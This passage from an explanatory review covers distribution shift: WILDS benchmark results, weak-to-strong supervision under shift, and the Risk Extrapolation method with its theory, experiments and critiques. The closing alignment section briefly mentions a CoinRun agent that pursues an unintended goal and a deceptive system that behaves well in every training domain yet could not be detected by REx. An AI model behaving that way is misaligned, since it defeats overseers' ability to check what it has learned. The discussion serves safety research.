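where the sum runs over pairs of training domains d and e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If features have the same statistics at every hospital, the hope is that a classifier built on them will also work at the next one. The researchers did not test REx.

WILDS reports 28 comparisons of other training methods with ERM, leaving out CORAL and IRM on the wheat dataset because neither adapts easily to object detection. Only four of the 28 beat ERM: three on CivilComments, and CORAL on iWildCam, which scored 32.8 against ERM's 31.0. Elsewhere the methods often did worse than ERM. CORAL scored 59.5% at Camelyon17's test hospital against 70.3% for ERM, and IRM identified 8.2% of the cell treatments in RxRx1 against 29.9% for ERM.

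A method can narrow the gap between familiar and new domains while lowering accuracy on both. On code completion, IRM's gap was 3.0 points, compared with 7.5 for ERM, but IRM was less accurate on familiar repositories (67.3% against 75.4%) and on new ones (64.3% against 67.9%).

On CivilComments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments explains most of this gain. When Koh and colleagues used standard training with equal numbers of each, the model reached 69.2%, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds. CORAL and IRM reached 65.6% and 66.3% with a similar rebalancing, which reached 66.2% without either penalty.

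The other datasets mostly test domains that are absent from training, and neither CORAL nor group DRO was designed for that. Koh and colleagues were therefore optimistic that new methods would do better. According to Stanford AI Lab, within months a method called Fish, which encourages similar updates to the network across training domains, led the public leaderboard on several datasets. But *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the settings of standard training, the baseline, raised its score considerably, mainly on FMoW. It also found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, which makes it hard to tell during development whether a method is improving.

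### What the selection leaves out

Koh and colleagues picked datasets with large drops in performance, so WILDS cannot show how common such drops are. They looked at several other shifts and left them out. Models trained on reviews from some Amazon product categories often did nearly as well on others, and many of the shifts over time in Amazon and Yelp reviews caused only modest losses. The researchers also left out a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, although accuracy generally fell on new cell types. They did so partly because they couldn't train a model that worked on all the cell types, even when it had seen them all.

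WILDS leaves out a dataset of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task is to use what the officer could observe before the stop to predict whether the person had a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose the stop-and-frisk policy and any machine-learning version of it, and used the data only to study disparities. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of the weapons. Among the white pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 18.3% of the Hispanic and 13.5% of the Black pedestrians.

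This disparity was not due to shift, though it looks like a subpopulation shift, in which a model performs poorly on a group it has rarely seen. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. When the researchers trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, with the same number of examples, the figure for that group was 13.1%, slightly lower than before. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are less informative for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Nobody could run the same test on CivilComments, so part of its 36-point gap may have a similar cause.

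### Unlabelled data and pretrained models

Labels are expensive, but hospitals and wildlife cameras produce unlabelled images all the time. In December 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. It left out code completion, where the data always come with labels, and RxRx1, where unlabelled data are not usually available. This version, WILDS 2.0, kept the same labelled data and metrics, so earlier results remain comparable, according to the WILDS website.

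The clearest success was on Camelyon17, where the gap almost disappeared.

| Training on Camelyon17 | Training hospitals | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard, with randomly altered images | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| SwAV | 92.3% | 91.4% |

In Noisy Student, a trained model labels the new images, and a second model learns to predict those labels from distorted versions of the images. SwAV first trains a network to group distorted versions of the same image together, without using labels, and then trains it on the labelled data.

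This dataset was favourable because the random alterations included colour changes, which resemble the differences in staining between hospitals, and because both methods used unlabelled patches from the test hospital. The new data include 600,030 such patches. Using these patches is realistic for a hospital that can adapt a model before deploying it, but it doesn't help a developer who doesn't know where the model will be used next.

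Noisy Student also raised accuracy in FMoW's worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. On the other six datasets, no method clearly beat standard training. This was probably not due to a programming error, since every method except CORAL beat standard training on a common test of moving from photographs to sketches. The extra images contained useful information that the methods could not extract without labels. With true labels for those images, standard training on iWildCam scored 44.0 at new cameras instead of 32.2.

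Large pretrained models have since raised some scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Their method discourages the model from replacing its pretrained features with new ones. The fine-tuned model reached a macro F1 of 49.6 on iWildCam images from cameras seen in training and 38.1 on images from new cameras, and 42.8% accuracy in FMoW's worst region.

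The original baselines scored 31.0 at new cameras and 32.3 in the worst region. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same CLIP model gave 35.6 and 40.2, so most of the improvement came from starting with a better model. CLIP scored only 11.0 and 18.7 before fine-tuning, so pretraining alone was not enough. Morelli and colleagues used a medium-sized version of CLIP, and larger ones may do better. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) lists a larger fine-tuned CLIP model at 76.2 on both familiar and new cameras, which would mean no drop. However, that figure is probably plain accuracy, which had never fallen much.

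Progress on CivilComments has been slower. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% in the original WILDS experiments. In *UNMASK* (2026), the best method compared reached 71.8% with the language model BERT and 72.1% with the related model RoBERTa. This method retrains only the last layer of a network on rebalanced data. Standard training of BERT gave 59.0% in the same comparison.

### Weak supervisors on unfamiliar data

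Safety researchers have used WILDS data to study oversight. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes an AI agent that checks medical models and reports experiments on Camelyon17. The question of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves relates more directly to alignment. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model label the training data for a strong one. The strong model often outperforms its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

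The original experiments took all their data from one distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, examined what happens when the supervisor must also label data unlike its training data, like a radiologist reading scans from a different machine. They trained AlexNet, the weak model, on the WILDS training domains with correct labels. It then labelled images from new cameras, a new hospital or later years. The strong model, a pretrained vision transformer called DINO, learned from those labels and was tested on other images from the same new domains, so the shift affected only the supervisor.

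The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (A_s − A_w) / (A_t − A_w)

Here A_w is the weak model's accuracy, A_s is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, and A_t is the strong model's accuracy when trained on true labels. A PGR of 1 means the strong model was as accurate with the weak labels as with true ones, and a negative PGR means it was less accurate than the weak model.

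| Data | Weak model | Strong model, weak labels | Strong model, RAVEN | Strong model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Without a shift, the strong model recovered about 61% of the gap. On the three WILDS datasets it recovered an average of 1.8%. It did worse than its supervisor on FMoW and on 11 of 19 kinds of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures.

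Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, that uses several weak models (three in the table). The accuracy of weak models varies more on unfamiliar data, so it matters which one the strong model learns from. The strong model first trains only on examples where all the weak models agree. It then learns from a weighted average of their predictions, with the weights learned at the same time. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, without using any true labels.

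RAVEN recovered 16.1% of the gap on average, compared with 10.4% for a plain average of the weak models. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement, which is correct as a ratio, but about five-sixths of the gap remained. On Amazon reviews, with language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, RAVEN recovered 74.6% of the gap, compared with 10.9% for a single supervisor. That gap was four percentage points, from 68.2% to 72.2% accuracy, so even a small gain in accuracy closes a large share of it.

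The experiment closest to current alignment practice used human judgements of chatbot replies. A small model learned from judgements of which replies were more helpful. It then judged which replies were less harmful, and a larger model learned from those judgements. The researchers scored the result by how often GPT-4o preferred the larger model's replies. Plain weak supervision recovered 21.8% of the gap, close to the 23.3% it recovered when the small model had learned from judgements of harm. The run with the shift used three times as many training examples, so the similar scores don't show that the shift had no effect on performance. RAVEN recovered 58.9%.

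In the main experiments, the weak models differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human annotators. RAVEN's average recovery on the image datasets was 9.7% with weak models of different designs and 10.5% with weak models trained on different domains. Human supervisors may also share mistakes, especially if they have had the same training, and choosing the best of them does not help on questions they all get wrong.

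## Risk Extrapolation: training for equal risk across domains

Like the methods tested on WILDS, Risk Extrapolation (REx) compares training domains, but it also assumes that unseen domains will differ from the training domains in the same ways that those differ from one another, perhaps by much more. If grass is a slightly weaker sign of a cow in one country than in another, it might be a far weaker sign in a third, or even a sign that there is no cow.

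Group DRO doesn't prepare a model for that. Minimizing the worst training risk covers only the training domains and mixtures of them, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. With m training domains, the minimax version, MM-REx, minimizes

max Σ λₑRₑ(f) = (1 − mλ_min) · maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λ_min · Σ Rₑ(f),

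where the weights λₑ sum to 1 and none is below λ_min. Setting λ_min to 0 gives group DRO. If λ_min is negative, the worst domain gets a weight above 1 and every other domain gets the weight λ_min, so a low risk on one domain no longer helps if the risk on another stays high.

The variance version, V-REx, minimizes

Σ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

With β = 0, V-REx is standard training on domains of equal size. As β grows in V-REx, or λ_min falls in MM-REx, the method comes closer to requiring exactly equal risk in every training domain. With two domains, MM-REx in effect penalizes the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalizes the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

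### Coloured digits

The standard illustration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM. A model has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in both training and test, because a quarter of the digits are deliberately mislabelled.

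| Rule | Error, training domain 1 | Error, training domain 2 | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Go by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Real training uses a smoother loss, but error rates are enough to show which feature each method selects. ERM selects colour because colour's average error is 15%, against 25% for digit shape. Group DRO also selects colour, because colour's worst training error is 20%, which is below shape's 25%.

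The colour rule's errors sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025, so its V-REx score is 0.30 + 0.0025β. The shape rule's errors don't vary, so its score is 0.50 whatever β is, which is lower than the colour rule's once β exceeds 80. Under MM-REx, the colour rule scores 0.20 − 0.10λ_min and the shape rule 0.25, so the shape rule has the lower score once λ_min is below −0.5. Past these thresholds, both methods choose the shape rule despite its higher training error. A coin toss also has equal errors everywhere, but neither method chooses it over the shape rule because the objectives still include the errors themselves.

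The test domain fits the assumption behind REx exactly. Weights of 8 on the first training domain and −7 on the second give the colour rule an error of 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, the same as in the test domain. Weights of 10 and −9 would give an error of 1.10, which no real data could produce. The worst case in MM-REx can include such impossible domains, where some examples have negative probabilities. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this but leave open how these domains affect training.

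### Equal risk and causes

Krueger and colleagues proved that equal risk can be enough to find the causes of the label Y. Their theorem covers linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. If the training domains include three different interventions on every input variable, each fixing that variable at some value, then a linear model with the same mean squared error in all the domains must have the true causal weights.

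To prove this, suppose some of the model's weights are wrong, and take the affected variable furthest downstream in the causal order. An intervention that fixes this variable at x changes the model's error by an amount proportional to x and doesn't change the other sources of error. The risk, measured as mean squared error, is then a quadratic function of x, and a quadratic takes any value at most twice. Three different values of x therefore can't all give the same risk, so a model with equal risk across the domains must have the right weights.

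The theorem assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that Y is equally predictable for every input. It also needs many domains. A problem with 100 variables would need 300 interventions, but Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, and nobody chose how they differ.

A second theorem drops the assumption of a linear model but requires equal risk across the infinite set of possible interventions on the inputs. It is mainly useful for showing how REx differs from ERM. Even if the data included all those domains, ERM would choose features according to how much data came from each. If nearly all the data came from the two Colored MNIST training domains, ERM would still learn colour. In the doctoral thesis that includes the paper, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Krueger (2021) gives this as the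 reason not to expect good performance on a large, diverse dataset to solve the problem of generalizing to new domains.

### How IRM differs

IRM compares best predictions across domains, where REx compares risks. Its condition, that one classifier w be optimal for the features φ in every training domain, is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the sum of the risks:

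Σ [Rₑ(φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

Here φ gives the prediction and w is a single number that scales it. The derivative is zero in a domain if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss there. If the two labels in Colored MNIST are coded as +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, the best prediction from colour is ±0.6 in one training domain and ±0.8 in the other, so no single scale is best in both. The best prediction from shape is ±0.5 in both domains.

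Under pure covariate shift, the best prediction for each input is the same in every domain, so IRM has nothing to correct, but REx can still help. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a model that must guess whether a case is costly or cheap, knowing only how often each occurs. Calling a costly case cheap incurs a loss of 4, and the opposite mistake a loss of 2. If costly cases make up 10% of one training domain and 20% of the other, ERM and group DRO always answer "cheap", with average losses of 0.4 and 0.8 in the two domains. If every case in a new domain were costly, their average loss would be 4. REx answers "costly" two-thirds of the time, and its average loss is 1.33 whatever the proportions. This is useful if the proportions may change drastically, but it more than doubles the average loss in training.

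REx has the opposite weakness when some domains are inherently noisier. In the numerical example by Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂ and the domains differ in σ², a model that predicts aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²]σ² + b².

The risk is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a = 0 and b = 1. Requiring exactly equal risk therefore makes the model ignore the cause, X₁, and rely entirely on the effect, X₂, which is the spurious feature in this example. This model's risk is 1 in both domains, while the causal rule Y = X₁ has risks of 10 and 20.

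Krueger and colleagues derive the general form of this failure and confirm it in simulations. In one setting with varying noise in Y, the mean squared error in the weights on the effects of Y was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. They tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of Y in each domain from that domain's risk, but the correction did not work. The problem is likely to arise in practice. For example, if one hospital's labels are less reliable than another's, REx can equalize the risks by making the model worse at the hospital with the more reliable labels.

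### Experiments

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept all the settings of the IRM experiment and replaced only the penalty. The last row of the table is for a network trained on digits without colour, which shows how well a network can do from shape alone.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
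| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

V-REx's lead over IRM is smaller than the variation in IRM's results. More importantly, the settings were tuned on the test set, so Krueger and colleagues crossed out the scores in their table. The experiment shows that both penalties can make a network ignore colour, but it doesn't show that a developer could find the right settings without test data.

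One such setting is the timing of the penalty. The best results came from raising it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If the penalty is strong before the network has learned any useful features, it pushes the network towards giving the same answer for everything. If it comes too late, the network has already memorized the training examples, so its risk is close to zero in every domain and the penalty has almost no effect. Ordinary training, which includes neither the REx nor the IRM penalty, eventually drove both down, so a low penalty is poor evidence that a large network has learned stable features. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow, but they found this pattern in the same Colored MNIST runs and had not tried it elsewhere.

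*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) uses a simplified model to analyse how the IRM and V-REx penalties act while a feature's influence is still small. IRM's penalty initially grows with the average squared strength of the feature's link to the label, so it discourages every predictive feature, including stable ones. V-REx's penalty grows with the variance of that strength between domains, so it discourages only unstable features, provided that an untrained model has the same risk in every domain. If the starting risks differ, V-REx can encourage an unstable feature that predicts best in the domains with the highest starting risk.

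Krueger and colleagues also built three versions of Colored MNIST that add covariate shift by varying the proportions of the classes, the digits or the shades of colour between training domains. V-REx did significantly better than IRM on all three. To rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, they tried 340 random combinations for each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials on the three versions. These results support the claim about covariate shift, although V-REx also failed to beat chance in most of these trials.

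The robotics experiments used a sounder procedure. In simulated control tasks, the agent saw a noisy version of the robot's state plus noise-free copies of one or two of the state's components, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test. Relying on the copies can help the agent in training, but their scale is unreliable. The researchers tuned the settings on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and then ran two others, in which a finger spins an object and a figure walks. REx outperformed both ERM and IRM on these two tasks, averaged over ten runs. The change from 1 and 2 to 3 is exactly the kind of shift REx assumes, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform under other kinds.

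For images, the researchers used DomainBed, a suite that compares methods under the same rules. They chose settings using only held-out data from the training domains, and ran the four datasets that required the least computing power.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS: photographs from four collections | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
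| OfficeHome: everyday objects | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

Averaged over the four, ERM scored 70.7% and V-REx 70.6%. Even the large gain on Colored MNIST disappeared, probably because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours networks that use colour. A stock-market experiment also found no significant difference between methods. Across 20 splits of company data by year, ERM predicted whether a company's value would rise with 54.6% accuracy, IRM with 55.3% and REx with 55.5%.

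### Objections to invariance methods

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when such methods can work, given unlimited data from each domain. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d others have one that changes with the domain. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor with more than d training domains. With d or fewer, IRM relies on the changing features, and some predictor that uses only those features has lower training risk than the ideal one.

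This threshold helps explain why results on Colored MNIST overstate how well the methods work. The dataset has two training domains and only one changing feature, colour, so it meets the threshold. Photographs of cows have many changing features, and few datasets have more domains than changing features in such cases.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is always a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's penalized objective but matches ERM on domains far from the training domains. On the training domains, it behaves like the ideal predictor. If the changing features reverse their relation to the label, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend every theorem to related methods, including the variance penalty of REx. They don't show that training will find such a predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant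 Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the model can memorize them. They cite other work arguing that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially.

Kamath and colleagues found a separate fault in IRM's practical version. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each +1 or −1. Shape is now wrong only 10% of the time, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The truly invariant predictor uses only shape and has a loss of 0.18 in every domain. ERM's loss in the test domain is 0.28, and the practical version of IRM does worse, at 0.38.

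The algebra shows why. Let the prediction be a × shape + b × colour, and let c be the correlation of colour with the label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training and −0.8 in the test. The derivative in IRM's penalty is

a² + b² − 0.8a + cb(1.6a − 1).

At a = 0.625 the term with c disappears, and b = 0.33 makes the rest zero. The penalty is then zero in every domain, although the model still uses colour. REx avoids this solution because the loss depends on c only through cb(0.8a − 1), so two domains can have equal loss only if b = 0 or a = 1.25. The loss is lower with b = 0 and a = 0.8, where the predictor uses only shape.

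Kamath and colleagues raise another objection, which affects REx more than IRM. Even an invariant predictor can have different losses in different domains, for instance if shape predicts the label less reliably in one of them. IRM may then choose the wrong invariant predictor, while REx directly penalizes the right one. They also found IRM extremely fragile with finite samples, because a predictor that is invariant for the full distributions may not look invariant in the sampled data.

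By the end of 2021, Krueger wrote in his thesis that invariant prediction had achieved limited success in making deep networks robust. The one notable exception he gave was work by Wald and colleagues, who trained models to be calibrated in each domain, so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Use for alignment

Krueger's thesis presents REx and three other papers as relevant to alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their users intend. Krueger says reducing existential risk was not the main reason for choosing them, but thinks in retrospect that all four probably make some progress on alignment.

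The argument starts from the premise that a high benchmark score often shows that a system is capable but not that it is aligned, because systems often reach high scores in ways their designers did not expect. If only capability matters, any feature that predicts well is acceptable. Alignment also depends on whether the system generalizes as people would want, and the training data may not determine that. Two systems with the same test score can behave differently in a new situation, so testing them there gives evidence about what each has learned. This evidence can be hard to interpret. A very capable system might depart from human judgement because its concepts are better than ours, and people might be unable to tell this from a mistake.

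By this standard, REx's DomainBed scores provide little evidence about alignment. Colored MNIST provides more, because each answer shows which feature the model used. But REx favours features that are stable across the training domains, and a stable feature need not be the intended one. In CoinRun, an agent that ran to the end and one that sought the coin would have earned the same reward in every domain, however the original training levels were divided, so the REx penalty could not have told them apart. Moving the coin in a few levels helped because it supplied the missing variation. The same limit applies to a deceptive system that behaves well in every training domain.

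REx's weakness with noise would probably show up in reward models, which are trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. If the domains were groups of annotators or kinds of question, people would disagree more in some domains than in others, and REx could raise the loss on clear cases to match the loss on contested ones.

Plaut doubts that developers can solve the problem in advance. In Plaut's view, distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and creates uncertainty that no "universally correct" reward function can remove, so systems must detect it and act cautiously. Krueger also finds detection appealing for alignment, because users are often content with a system that avoids catastrophic mistakes by falling back on safe behaviour. Such a system doesn't need the right answer in an unfamiliar situation, but it has to detect that the situation is unfamiliar,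 which proved hard in CoinRun.
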